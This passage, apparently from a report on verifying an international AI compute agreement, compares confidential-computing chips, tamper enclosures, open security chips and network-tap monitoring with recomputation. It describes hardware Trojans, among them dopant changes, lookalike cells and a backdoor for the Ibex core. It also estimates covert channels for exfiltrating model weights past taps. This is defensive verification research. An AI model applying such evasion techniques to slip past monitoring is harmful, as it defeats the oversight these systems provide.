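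Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, so a full examination might take too long. Baker and colleagues suggest exposing a different layer in each of many copies of a chip. This would quickly reveal the common design, but the laboratory would see only one layer of each copy. If an altered chip differed in just one of 100 layers, the laboratory would have about a 1% chance of noticing, so s in the sampling formula would be 0.01. The laboratory could save time more safely by examining only the part of the chip that handles security, though it would miss alterations elsewhere.

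A perfect match shows only that the factory built the chip to the vendor's design. The verifier must also confirm that the design contains no deliberate weakness, but chip companies guard their designs closely. Laboratory inspection would not detect that someone had extracted a processor's key through TEE.fail, because that attack leaves the processor unchanged. It also could not show whether the vendor had kept a copy of the key.

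Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer the authority to approve a chip's software from the vendor to the verifier. That would help against hostile firmware updates. The transfer may not be possible on existing chips, since some of the code that runs first is in memory that nobody can edit. The prover would also have to let a rival control what its chips could run, unless updates needed approval from both sides.

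| Addition | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Joint cameras and guards | New physical attacks on servers | Keys stolen earlier, devices already hidden inside, and software attacks |
| Tamper-evident enclosures | Unnoticed opening of a server between inspections | Anything inside before sealing, and software attacks |
| Random removal of chips | Alterations to many chips, if the laboratory can recognise them | A single altered chip, weaknesses in the shared design, and copied keys |
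| Jointly chosen host software | Attacks that need a hostile hypervisor or startup firmware, and unrecorded virtual machines | Flaws in the chosen software, and hostile firmware signed by the vendor |
| Neutral data centre | Physical attacks while the verifier tests the model | False records from the prover's building, and backdoors in the centre's own chips |

### Six obstacles to trusting AI chips

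Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic than the Oxford initiative about the chips themselves. From a literature review and 18 expert interviews, they identify six obstacles to confidence in the security features of AI chips. They apply the same analysis to the other high-performance processors in a cluster.

1. **Mixed track record.** In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Some products have improved, however, and iPhones are now much harder to break into than they were ten years ago.
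2. **Weak security practices.** Interviewees said chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Even companies that reward people for reporting flaws seldom pay more than $100,000. Nvidia's AI chips also use a general-purpose control processor for security instead of a simpler, dedicated one.
3. **Performance.** Security features can slow a chip down or delay its release, and customers mainly pay for speed.
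4. **Untrusted suppliers.** The verifier may not trust the companies that designed and manufactured the chip.
5. **Untrusted surroundings.** The prover controls the building and the networks around the chip.
6. **Difficulty of repair.** Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but a flaw in the hardware usually remains for the life of the chip.

The Oxford scheme's additions mainly address the fifth obstacle, though laboratory study helps a little with the fourth. The other four remain because cameras and inspectors cannot change how vendors designed the chips already in use.

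Baker and colleagues conclude that, without a major effort, security features built into AI chips will probably have irreparable flaws that let a prover bypass them, though they leave open the possibility that existing features are good enough. Both reports appeared in July 2025, before the TEE.fail, DDRop and Mior attacks became public. Those attacks targeted the server processors beside the AI chips and support the more pessimistic view.

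The disagreement is smaller than it may seem, because the Oxford initiative also wants more research into whether confidential computing can resist extremely sophisticated attackers, and says that no civilian AI data centre is currently thought to be safe from a capable state. It puts more hope in combining several imperfect checks.

### Enclosures that reveal or punish tampering

A sealed enclosure would protect servers when cameras fail or inspectors are away. To stop TEE.fail and DDRop, it would have to surround the server processor and its memory as well as the AI chips.

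*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys options including tamper-evident enclosures and enclosures that respond to tampering automatically. A fine electrical mesh can detect a hole, or a radio inside can detect changes in how its signals reflect from the walls. The enclosure can then erase the keys the chip needs to start. Some commercial security modules already do this. More drastic designs would destroy the chip with heat, acid or high voltage.

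An attacker might try to disable the sensors by cutting the power, but batteries could keep them running, even during shipment. Alternatively, the enclosure itself can be a physically unclonable function, so that the chip's key depends on the enclosure's electrical properties. A hole changes those properties, and the key is lost even if the power is off.

Most research on such protection has involved small devices such as smart cards. AI chips draw hundreds of watts, and an enclosure has to let that heat escape without giving an attacker a way in. When O'Gara and colleagues wrote, nobody had extensively tested existing anti-tamper methods on AI training chips. They also warn that sealed enclosures would make failed parts harder to repair.

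False alarms could be expensive too. With 1,250 servers and one false alarm per server every ten years, the data centre would have 125 false alarms a year, or about one every three days. If each destroyed eight chips worth $30,000 apiece, the annual loss would be $30 million. Erasing a key instead would do less damage, but inspectors would have to examine the server and install a new key before the server could be used again.

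Scher and Thiergart give a medium feasibility rating to enclosures that destroy a chip's capabilities, and estimate that they would take one to five years to develop. Some versions could fit existing chips, but others would need new ones. They estimate one to four years for suitable enclaves, but are unsure whether current chips could resist a determined state.

A tamper-evident enclosure may be enough to deter a covert adversary, but a state that is ready to leave the treaty can break the seals and keep using the chips. A tamper-proof enclosure would prevent this by destroying the chips if the state broke in, but a state might refuse to have a rival's self-destruct device around some of its most valuable computers, even if it intended to comply.

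### The cost of replacing insecure chips

If existing chips proved too insecure, governments might have to replace them. Baker and colleagues illustrate the cost with 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each:

4,000,000 × $30,000 = $120 billion.

The number of chips comes from an estimate of Nvidia's data-centre shipments in 2023 alone. By July 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said the number of AI chips in the world's data centres was entering the range of millions to tens of millions. At the same price, replacing 10 million to 30 million chips would cost $300 billion to $900 billion.

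The actual cost to a treaty could be much lower because companies regularly buy new chips anyway. A slow transition would cost only the difference in price between a secure chip and the one they would otherwise have bought. A treaty might also exempt small or older systems. But a slow transition has a drawback, because a new chip design can take several years to reach production, and companies keep installing the old kind in the meantime.

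If the server processors were the only weak point, governments might not have to replace the AI chips. Replacing only the processors would cost far less, since a typical server has two of them for every eight AI chips. However, unless a processor that restores freshness is available, governments may have no suitable replacement to buy. A new processor would also come with a key from its vendor.

### A commercial chip inside a new system

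The Oxford scheme could use the same AI chips that cloud companies use today, but the system around them would be new. A cloud customer's trusted computing base is mostly the chip, its firmware and the software in the enclave. The governments' trusted computing base would also include the cameras, seals, inspectors, host software and neutral data centre. If any of these failed, a valid attestation might mean nothing.

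The Oxford scheme would also change the commercial threat model, because the operator could no longer freely choose its host software or open its servers. Those restrictions would provide much of the protection that the enclave provides for a cloud customer.

The initiative notes that only the neutral data centre strictly needs confidential computing, because other equipment could produce the commitments in the prover's building. The commercial enclave would then run where it is strongest, in a data centre whose guards answer to both sides. The two governments would still have to agree on whose chips to install there and whose keys to trust.

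## Open security chips as a replacement root of trust

Most of an AI chip does arithmetic. A much smaller part, the root of trust, holds the signing key, checks the firmware and signs attestation reports. A rival state would doubt this part, so a treaty could replace it with a design that both governments can read and keep the rest of the chip.

Engineers have already published designs for open security chips. Publication mainly helps a government judge whether a design is sound. To rely on the chip, the government would also need to believe that the manufactured chip matches the design and that nobody else knows the chip's key.

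### OpenTitan and Caliptra

OpenTitan is a complete security chip with its own processor and memory. Google and its partners developed it over seven years, and the nonprofit lowRISC maintains it. Anyone can download the hardware's source code, the firmware and the tests. Nuvoton, a Taiwanese company, makes the first version, called Earl Grey. In March 2026, Google announced that Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale and that it expected to start using the chip in its data centres later that year (*OpenTitan shipping in production*, 2026).

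Caliptra is a block of circuitry that chip companies can build into data-centre chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia began the project within the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs. Its specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, covers server processors, AI accelerators, network cards and storage drives. The project publishes the circuit design and firmware, but each chip company must fit the block into its own chip, manufacture it and get it certified.

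### From the first instruction to a signed identity

Both designs use a method called DICE, which derives a chain of keys from one secret and the hashes of the programs that start. In Caliptra, the steps are as follows:

1. The hardware reads an encrypted secret from the chip's fuses, decrypts it and derives a factory identity key. It then erases the decrypted secret. The chip company certified this identity during manufacture.
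2. Caliptra combines the factory secret with any random values that the chip's owner has added, and derives an owner identity key. The factory identity signs a certificate for it.
3. Code in read-only memory checks the signature on the first firmware program, hashes the program and derives another key. The owner identity signs a certificate that contains the hash and shows whether debugging is on.
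4. The first program does the same for Caliptra's main firmware.
5. The rest of the chip starts its own firmware and gives Caliptra the hashes. Caliptra signs them when a verifier asks for a report.

In simplified form, each program's secret is

K_new = HMAC(K_old, H(program)),

where H is a hash function and HMAC is a keyed hash that nobody can reverse to find K_old. A changed program therefore gets a different key and a different measurement, even if the vendor gives it the same version number. AMD's attestation keys, by contrast, change only with the version number.

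The owner identity stays the same when the firmware changes. Two governments keeping a register of chips could therefore record this identity once, instead of visiting the data centre after every update as they would have to with AMD's keys.

OpenTitan starts in a similar way. Its read-only memory checks a program signed by the chip's maker, and that program checks the owner's software.

### Evidence that the design is sound

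Developers run more than 40,000 tests on OpenTitan every night, and Google reports that these tests exercise over 90% of the design. Such tests are good at finding mistakes but may miss a flaw that someone has hidden on purpose.

*Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how Fraunhofer AISEC, an outside research institute in Germany, attacked finished chips. Its engineers etched and milled chips open, measured their power use and electromagnetic signals to look for leaked keys, and fired lasers at them to cause errors. The work led to several improvements in the design. The article does not list the vulnerabilities or give success rates, but the test software is public, so a suspicious government could repeat the experiments in its own laboratory.

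NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra's published code. According to a CHIPS Alliance (2025) presentation, auditors have since reviewed the circuit design, the read-only memory and the firmware. The presentation describes Caliptra as "ready" for US government tests of its cryptography, which does not mean it has passed them.

Publishing a chip's design also lets outsiders find flaws in it. bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x* describes a mostly open security chip that the hardware designer Bunnie Huang built in unused space on a commercial chip. A reader of the published circuits pointed out in the comments that one encryption unit appeared to use a protection that researchers showed in 2005 to be leaky. Huang, who had not designed that unit, agreed that it might be vulnerable. A customer would probably never have seen this problem in a closed chip.

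Certification can penalize this openness. As Huang understands the Common Criteria rules, a flaw counts as more serious if public source code makes it easier to find, so an open chip may score worse than a closed one with the same flaw. Two rival governments would want the opposite rule, because both have the resources to study a closed chip anyway.

### From source code to silicon

The published source describes what a circuit should do. Design software turns it into a layout showing the shape and position of every transistor and wire. A factory then makes the chip from the layout. Most of the design software is proprietary. In *Sustainable Open-Source Silicon*, Rizzo (2026) suggests that the lack of open design tools may be the biggest obstacle to open chips. Huang estimates that it could take more than a decade to develop an open system able to produce competitive chips.

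The two governments could shorten that wait by agreeing on one layout, having each side's engineers check it against the source, and computing its hash. Inspectors from both sides could then follow the files into the factory.

A security chip can be fairly slow, so it could be made on an older manufacturing line, which produces larger features that are easier to photograph. Both sides could watch the masks (the plates that carry the pattern for each layer) and jointly seal the finished chips. Joint custody would help against a common attack, in which one factory employee or someone who intercepts the design files changes the layout. It would help less against a factory whose managers were cooperating with one government, since inspectors may not understand every step of the process.

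After production, a laboratory could dismantle a random sample of chips. The sample can be small because an altered mask repeats the same change on every wafer. For example, if a mask holds 50 copies of the chip and someone alters one copy, 2% of the chips will carry the change, and a random sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If inspectors record which mask position each chip came from, they can examine one chip from each of the 50 positions and be certain that the sample includes an altered one.

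### Changes that leave the layout intact

The laboratory still has to recognise the alteration. Factories dope silicon, adding traces of other elements so that regions of it conduct differently. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) showed in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* that an attacker could sabotage a circuit by changing only the doping of a few transistors. An inverter, which normally turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, could be made to always output 1 without changing its wires or visible shapes.

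Becker and colleagues applied this to a design based on the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator encrypts a counter c with a key K to produce a 128-bit number:

r = AES_K(c).

The altered transistors fix bits of K and c, leaving only n bits that an attacker cannot predict. The encryption still scrambles the output, so it passes the generator's built-in test and standard tests of randomness. If n is 32, there are about 4.3 billion possible outputs, and a computer that tries a million a second can try them all within 72 minutes. A chip that used such a generator to create its identity key would look normal and produce valid signatures, but the attacker could work out the key.

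The method was easier to detect than Becker and colleagues had assumed. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues removed a test chip's upper layers and distinguished all four combinations of doping with an electron microscope. Doping affects how charge builds up under the beam, which changes the brightness of the image. However, imaging the doping may require up to 16 times as many pictures as imaging a layer of metal wiring. *Trojan Awakener* (2021) instead uses a laser to image the state of a chip's logic and find dormant malicious circuits.

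Attackers can also tamper with a chip using ordinary parts. Designers assemble chips from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits for simple functions. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023), one team swapped some of these cells in the layouts of real chips, and another tried to find the differences in microscope images. The second team found every change on the chips with 90-, 65- and 40-nanometre features but missed some on the 28-nanometre chip.

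Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. Their improved method found every swap, but they showed that a better-informed attacker could have evaded it. At all four sizes, some cells with opposite functions looked the same, such as one that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1. The problem was worst at 28 nanometres, and came mainly from the cells' design rather than poor image quality.

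Dorschel and colleagues used lookalike cells to design a backdoor for Ibex, the processor core inside OpenTitan. The backdoor lets an ordinary program gain privileges that the processor should deny it, and would not show up in the kind of images they studied. They propose identifying the lookalike cells in advance and building the chip without them, with little effect on its size or speed. This would not stop changes to doping, which their study excluded, so a treaty laboratory would probably need the slower imaging as well.

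### A separate chip or a built-in block

These results favour a separate security chip over a block inside the AI chip. A block such as Caliptra must be made on the same factory line as the rest of the chip, and leading AI chips have much finer features than the 28-nanometre chip on which inspectors already missed changes. But a separate chip has to communicate over exposed wires. CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled attacker can defeat a separate root of trust by placing an interposer on its connection to the memory that stores the firmware.

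| | Separate chip, such as Earl Grey | Built-in block, such as Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing line | Can be an older one chosen by both sides | The AI chip's own line |
| Cost of dismantling a sample | A cheap chip | An entire AI chip, at perhaps $30,000 |
| Connection to the AI chip | Wires that an interposer can reach | Inside the chip |
| Use with existing AI chips | Possible with a modified circuit board | Impossible |

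Tamper-evident enclosures could protect the wires of a separate chip. The two sides could then examine their root of trust more thoroughly, but they would have to guard the chip's surroundings for years.

### Who else knows the key

Even if a chip matches a sound design, someone may have copied its key. Caliptra lets the chip company create the factory secret outside the chip, inside it, or by combining both sources. Creating it inside gives fewer people a chance to copy it, but the verifier then depends on the chip's random-number generator, the kind of circuit that Becker and colleagues sabotaged.

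Caliptra's specification includes a defense against theft of the factory secret. The chip has two 16-byte slots that its owner can fill with random values after delivery. These values change the owner identity, so someone who copied only the factory secret can no longer calculate it. The owner must register the new identity under controlled conditions, because a thief with the factory secret could otherwise submit a false one.

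Under a treaty, the prover and the verifier could each fill one slot in a joint ceremony. Neither side would know the other's value, and guessing 16 random bytes is infeasible, so the prover could not calculate the key even with the vendor's records. This would use up both slots, so the two sides could not renew the identity later. The values would also pass through the surrounding AI chip on their way to the fuses, and a malicious chip could copy them. Caliptra's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip's package, but a state might be able to read the fuses that way.

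A physically unclonable function, or PUF, avoids storing a secret in fuses. One common type uses ordinary memory cells, which settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Tiny manufacturing differences make most cells settle the same way every time, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. The chip therefore holds no stored key that could be photographed while the power is off.

Some cells change between starts, so the chip has to correct errors. If each cell has a 5% chance of changing, the chance that 256 cells all repeat their earlier values is 0.95^256, or about two in a million. A simple correction scheme uses 11 cells for each bit of the key. When the chip is new, it records which cells in each group differ from the first, without recording the first cell's value. At later starts, it uses this record to line up the 11 cells and takes a majority vote. With this scheme, the chip recovers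 the wrong key about once in 670 starts, and it can then try again. Real designs use more efficient codes.

The factory could still read a PUF's secret through a test connection. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* also reviews physical attacks on PUFs. So confidence in the key depends partly on inspecting the silicon.

### Sharing or transferring signing authority

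Caliptra allows an owner to certify a chip's identity separately from the vendor, so two governments could each examine a chip and issue their own certificate for it. Like a joint register of chips, this would expose nonexistent chips that the vendor had made up, but it would not expose copied keys.

Caliptra's firmware needs signatures from both the vendor and the owner, and attestation reports identify the owner's key. If the chip stores a hash of that key in its fuses and passes the hash to Caliptra, Caliptra will reject firmware that lacks the owner's signature. Making the verifier the owner would therefore stop the vendor from secretly installing hostile firmware.

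The two governments could split the owner's key so that they can sign only together, which would avoid giving a rival sole control over the prover's chips. The treaty would then need a procedure for urgent security fixes that one side refused to sign. Commercial customers, by contrast, want to update their chips on their own schedule, and Google promotes OpenTitan's ownership transfer as a way to do this by moving away from joint signing.

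### What the security block can see

Even a perfect security block depends on the larger chip for much of its information. In Caliptra's simpler mode, the rest of the AI chip hashes its own firmware and sends Caliptra the result. If the chip starts one version of the firmware and sends the hash of another, Caliptra will sign a false report with a genuine key. The specification lists this threat but leaves the space for a remedy blank.

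A newer mode improves on this by requiring firmware to pass through Caliptra, or get its approval, before it runs. The AI chip's circuits must still load the approved program and run it faithfully. A hidden circuit elsewhere on the chip could replace the program after approval. Ordinary software bugs could have the same effect, as could memory attacks like DDRop, because checking firmware at startup does not ensure that later memory reads return the most recently written data. A separate security chip can observe even less of what happens inside the AI chip.

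Replacing the root of trust therefore does more to limit the vendor's control over keys and security firmware than to prevent false measurements. The verifier would still have to trust billions of transistors that nobody had fully inspected, or find other evidence of what they were computing.

### How much priority open chips deserve

Gloria Z argues that "open hardware is the way". Rivals already share encryption methods and the Linux operating system, which anyone can examine, and Gloria Z expects them to share security hardware too. Gloria Z was pessimistic about open chips until companies began supporting projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from the blockchain infrastructure company Flashbots, also describes a verifiable chip supply chain as achievable.

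Foresight Institute's *Project Sovereign* (2026) describes an effort by Sudo ML and Quintus Kilbourn to build open chips that users can check for themselves instead of trusting the manufacturer or a cloud provider. It sets out goals but does not report tests of a finished chip.

Other people working on AI verification would give mutually trusted chips low priority. They note that nuclear laboratories failed for three decades to produce a complex electronic device that both sides could trust, and that research has shown hidden changes can be very small. A new chip also takes years to develop, while a treaty may have to cover the chips already in data centres. They would rather have each side use processors it trusts, compare the results, and reserve joint inspection for very simple parts.

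The case for giving open security chips low priority is strong for an agreement that has to start soon, and for any plan that relies on one chip's signature alone. It is weaker for chips still in design. Companies are developing Caliptra for commercial reasons, and governments could ask them now to leave the owner's two slots empty and to support an owner's key in the fuses. That would cost little and give a later treaty a way to reduce its dependence on the vendor without replacing the chips again.

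## Monitoring from outside the chip with network taps

An inspector who cannot trust a chip can still monitor the cables that connect it to the outside world. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a monitoring system based on this idea. MIRI, where Naci Cankaya works on technical governance, published the paper in June 2026. It is a working draft (version 0.2), and Cankaya asks engineers and security experts to point out its mistakes.

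The system starts with network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable. Each tap hashes the traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the prover keeps the traffic itself. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the prover takes the matching records to a guarded room in its own data centre. There, computers belonging to each side redo the recorded work and check one another's results.

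Cankaya advises researchers to give mutually trusted chips much lower priority, calling such trust "borderline impossible between rival nations". The reasons include the nuclear laboratories' record and the difficulty of finding hidden changes in silicon. A single trustworthy processor would not be enough, because the parts that turn light from an optical fibre into bits also contain complex chips. Under the proposal, each side relies on its own digital devices, and both have to trust only a few optical parts simple enough to inspect.

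The system also has to fit existing data centres. Cankaya wants governments to be able to install it within weeks or months, using parts that companies already make. It should cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

Treaty verification has a harsher threat model than any chip vendor's. The prover is a government working with all its companies, and the verifier is a similar group that would steal the prover's models if it could. The hardest violation to detect would be using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. A total count of computation would not reveal this, so the monitoring system has to keep evidence of each piece of work.

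### One request through the system

Suppose a user sends a question to a chatbot that runs on a few hundred AI chips. The question arrives encrypted, and a gateway decrypts it before passing it on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for a network tap that would sit just behind this gateway, where the text is readable.

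The tap cannot identify which packets belong to the question, so it hashes them in fixed-size groups with everything else on the cable. It hashes the outgoing answer the same way. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word). If one user's answer takes 120 packets and the next user's takes 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 packets of the second. The prover keeps a manifest listing the files and messages that each hash covers.

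Both sides store the hashes and note when each one arrived. The prover also recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to make sure the tap has sent nothing else. A hash of a single token would not keep that token secret, because the verifier could hash a model's vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens in advance and look up the match. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by computing each hash over many packets.

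Weeks later, the verifier picks that first hash. The prover must supply both users' questions, the matching parts of the answers and the details needed to repeat the computation. In the guarded room, each side's computer then does the following:

1. It hashes the records and compares the result with the hash from the tap.
2. It runs the declared model on the questions and checks that the answers match.
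3. It checks that the treaty permits the model and that nobody used it for a forbidden purpose.
4. It compares its verdict with those of the other computers.

If the computers agree and find no problem, the only information that leaves the room is that the hash passed. A prover who cannot produce matching records fails the check outright. If the recomputed answer is different, the prover may have lied about the work, or there may have been a technical fault. If the computers disagree, no verdict leaves the room and the two sides investigate. Cankaya has not yet worked out how investigators would distinguish a fault from fraud.

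### Optical parts that both sides can inspect

An optical splitter divides the light in one fibre between two others. The simplest kind consists of glass fibres fused together, with no electronics, so an inspector can examine it under a microscope. When the verifier's tap sends out a hash, the splitter carries the signal to both the verifier and the prover, who can confirm that it contains only the correct hash.

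The prover might still suspect the tap of hiding information in the timing or colour of its light. The hash therefore passes through a forwarding device that the prover controls. This device converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and controls when the signal is sent on. Since the prover could now alter the hash, another splitter returns a copy of the forwarded signal to the verifier's tap, which compares it with the original.

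The verifier's requests have to enter the guarded room without giving the machines inside a way to send anything out. A one-way link, or data diode, does this with a laser only at the sending end and a light sensor only at the receiving end. An isolator between them blocks light travelling backwards, and the prover can use more splitters to watch for any that gets through.

The prover could also hide messages in parts of a packet that computers may fill in freely, such as the port number. The tap's equipment overwrites these fields with random numbers, but whoever chose the numbers could use them to send messages too. The prover and verifier therefore each commit to a number, x and y, before revealing it. The equipment combines the two numbers bit by bit:

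r = x ⊕ y.

If at least one side chooses its number at random, r is also random, and neither side can control it.

### Computers that check one another

Cankaya recommends putting at least three small clusters of computers in the guarded room. The prover would trust one, the verifier another and a third party the last. They could fit into three server racks. They should come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible, because machines with the same flaw could give the same wrong verdict.

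Repeating AI work requires fast processors, which are too complex to inspect fully. Each side therefore divides the job between a small controller and a fast processor. The controller, which is simple enough for its owner to secure, holds the prover's claimed result. It sends only the inputs to the fast processor, then compares the processor's answer with the claimed result. Because the fast processor never receives the claimed result, it cannot copy it.

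This protection might fail if the prover designed the fast processor, because the prover also supplies the inputs and could hide the false answer in them for the processor to find. A verifier would be safer with processors from its own suppliers.

The room needs stricter protection against leaks than the rest of the data centre, because the verifier's machines there handle the prover's model weights and users' data. A machine could be programmed to leak one bit by causing a fault that blocks a verdict. The two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

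Cankaya would replace the room with zero-knowledge proofs if they became good enough. The prover could then show, without revealing the data to the verifier's machines, that a declared computation gave the recorded answer. One such system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 10,800 proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the work broke the rules. However, current proofs use whole-number arithmetic and do not exactly reproduce the rounding errors of AI chips.

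### Repeating a computation exactly

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. If a computer keeps four digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, because each sum rounds down, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. An AI chip adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together).

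A verifier who tolerates small differences gives the prover somewhere to hide information. Cankaya and colleagues use an estimate from earlier research that about 0.1 bits per token could escape this way. In a data centre with 200,000 AI chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

A prover with full control of the answers could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

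Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that these differences are usually predictable. Repeated runs gave identical results when the type of Nvidia chip, the software, the batch size and the other settings stayed the same. The exceptions were some models in compressed integer formats, whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. In a test on part of the small language model Qwen3-4B with a 4,000-token input, the program matched all 71 million intermediate values exactly.

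To allow such a check, the prover would have to record the chip type, the exact weights, how the model is divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size changes while the model is running, so this adds little record-keeping. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes the alternative of repeating the work on an isolated copy of the prover's own system and using a device the verifier controls for rougher checks.

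Exact results could also help with completeness. If a prover secretly adds requests to a batch, the rounding in the declared answers may change, which would reveal the addition. But for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, Cankaya found that batch size no longer affected the rounding while the model read the prompt. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has also developed software that gives the same results at any batch size. A treaty might therefore have to require software whose rounding varies with batch size.

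*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), on auditing proprietary AI services, is less encouraging. It reports that recomputing a model's work in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, produced errors too large for meaningful guarantees. Using 32-bit numbers made the errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. The two findings are probably compatible, because Cankaya's program reproduces the order of the additions and ordinary recomputation may not.

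Training is harder to repeat than inference (running a finished model), which is all Cankaya tested. Some common training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, though developers can use predictable alternatives and some already do. One critic of the draft warned that every program and update would have to stay repeatable, which could slow honest work and encourage companies to move to unmonitored chips. After Cankaya replied, the critic accepted that the burden was smaller for inference but still considered training a serious problem.

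The checks need little computing power. Cankaya estimates that a verifier would need about 3.8 × 10^18 operations to recompute 3,200 exchanges of 6,000 tokens each on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second could finish in a little over an hour. Imitating the AI chips in software would be slower and would occupy tens to hundreds of ordinary processors.

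### Secret work that sends out short messages

The taps do not stop a prover from running a secret computation on monitored chips. They are meant to stop the results from getting out. Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much information could still escape through a tapped connection, and their figures imply the following times for a one-terabyte model:

| Hidden route | Estimated rate | Time to send one terabyte |
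|---|---|---|
| Small differences in answers, if the verifier tolerates them | 40 million bits a second | About 2.3 days |
| The number of packets in each hundredth of a second, on one link | 1,900 bits a second | About 130 years |
| Pretended hardware failures | About 1,200 bits a day | About 18 million years |

The order of packets from different users could carry much more information, so the tap's equipment would also have to put the packets in a fixed order.

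Signals could also bypass the tap, for example by radio, sound or the power lines. Verifiers could weaken them with enclosures and filters or mask them with noise. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep these leaks below a few thousand bits a second than to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits a second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but sending a 1,000-character message would take eight seconds. A prover could therefore run a forbidden model inside the data centre and receive short, valuable answers, such as a description of a flaw in a rival's software. The prover could easily send instructions in, because the tap does not restrict what users write in their questions.

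The verifier could make secret work harder by filling a machine's spare memory with random data and asking for pieces of it without warning. Reading local memory takes up to about 0.2 microseconds, while fetching data from another machine takes one or two microseconds, so a slow answer would suggest that the machine had used the space for something else. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network.

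Monitoring a training run also requires more than taps on users' traffic. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than they send outside. The monitored area could include the whole cluster, so this exchange never crosses the area's boundary. Otherwise, taps would have to sample the fast internal links. The engineering company Amodo Design is investigating whether splitters can work at those speeds.

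### Tests and costs so far

Nobody has built the full system. Cankaya and colleagues have tested their tap only as a simulation. The simulated tap handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, about 2,500 times as much.

Speed is probably not the main obstacle. Other researchers have built equipment that rewrites packets at 100 billion bits a second, and the German stock exchange uses 60 devices to tap and time-stamp its traffic. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 billion bits a second with 13% of its circuits, which is more than the roughly 320 billion bits a second that a data centre with 100,000 AI chips would send out. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Finding out whether the device could withstand attacks by a state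 would take longer, and they recommend that specialists try to break it.

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre. For 100,000 AI chips at $30,000 each, 0.01% of the price of the chips alone is $300,000. Storing the traffic would cost more. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the prover would need about €22.5 million worth of hard drives for each year of records in the worst case. That is less than 1% of the price of the chips.

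### Other proposals for monitoring from outside

The network scheme from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also creates commitments to the traffic that crosses a boundary around the chips, but it sends the evidence to a neutral data centre. Cankaya would keep the evidence in the prover's building, so the prover's secrets never have to leave, but the two sides would need a guarded room in every monitored data centre. Cankaya leaves open whether a few shared rooms would be safer.

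Cankaya's target of weeks or months covers only the installation and not all the research that has to come first, so it can't be compared directly with the Oxford initiative's few years.

Baker and colleagues count network taps as one of six largely independent layers of verification. Another off-chip layer uses analogue sensors to measure properties such as a chip's power use. Three more depend on people, including whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think a full version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, but when they wrote in 2025, some of the technology still had to be built or stress-tested. Cankaya relies mainly on taps and treats memory tests as optional.

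*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a similar system that does not require an exact match. The verifier measures how well a permitted computation predicts each token in the prover's output. In information theory, a token with predicted probability p carries

−log₂ p

bits of unexplained information. A token with a probability of 50% carries one bit, and a token with a probability of 99% carries about 0.014. Adding these up gives a limit on how much a secret computation could have sent out. The recomputation could take place in an enclosure that one side controls, or the prover could use zero-knowledge proofs. So far, the researchers have only sketched a plan for a prototype.

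### Which assumptions change

A key stolen with TEE.fail would not help a prover deceive a verifier who uses network taps, because the verifier does not rely on signatures from the monitored chips or on the vendor's root key. The verifier does have to rely on other assumptions.

| Assumption | Commercial enclave | Taps and recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor uses its root key honestly | Needed | Not needed |
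| Keys inside the monitored chips stay secret | Needed | Not needed |
| Every outside connection passes through a tap | Not needed | Needed |
| Another computer can repeat the work | Not needed | Needed |
| Guards protect the equipment | Left to the operator | Needed, with both sides involved |
| Each side has some computers it can trust | The customer trusts the vendor's chip | Needed |
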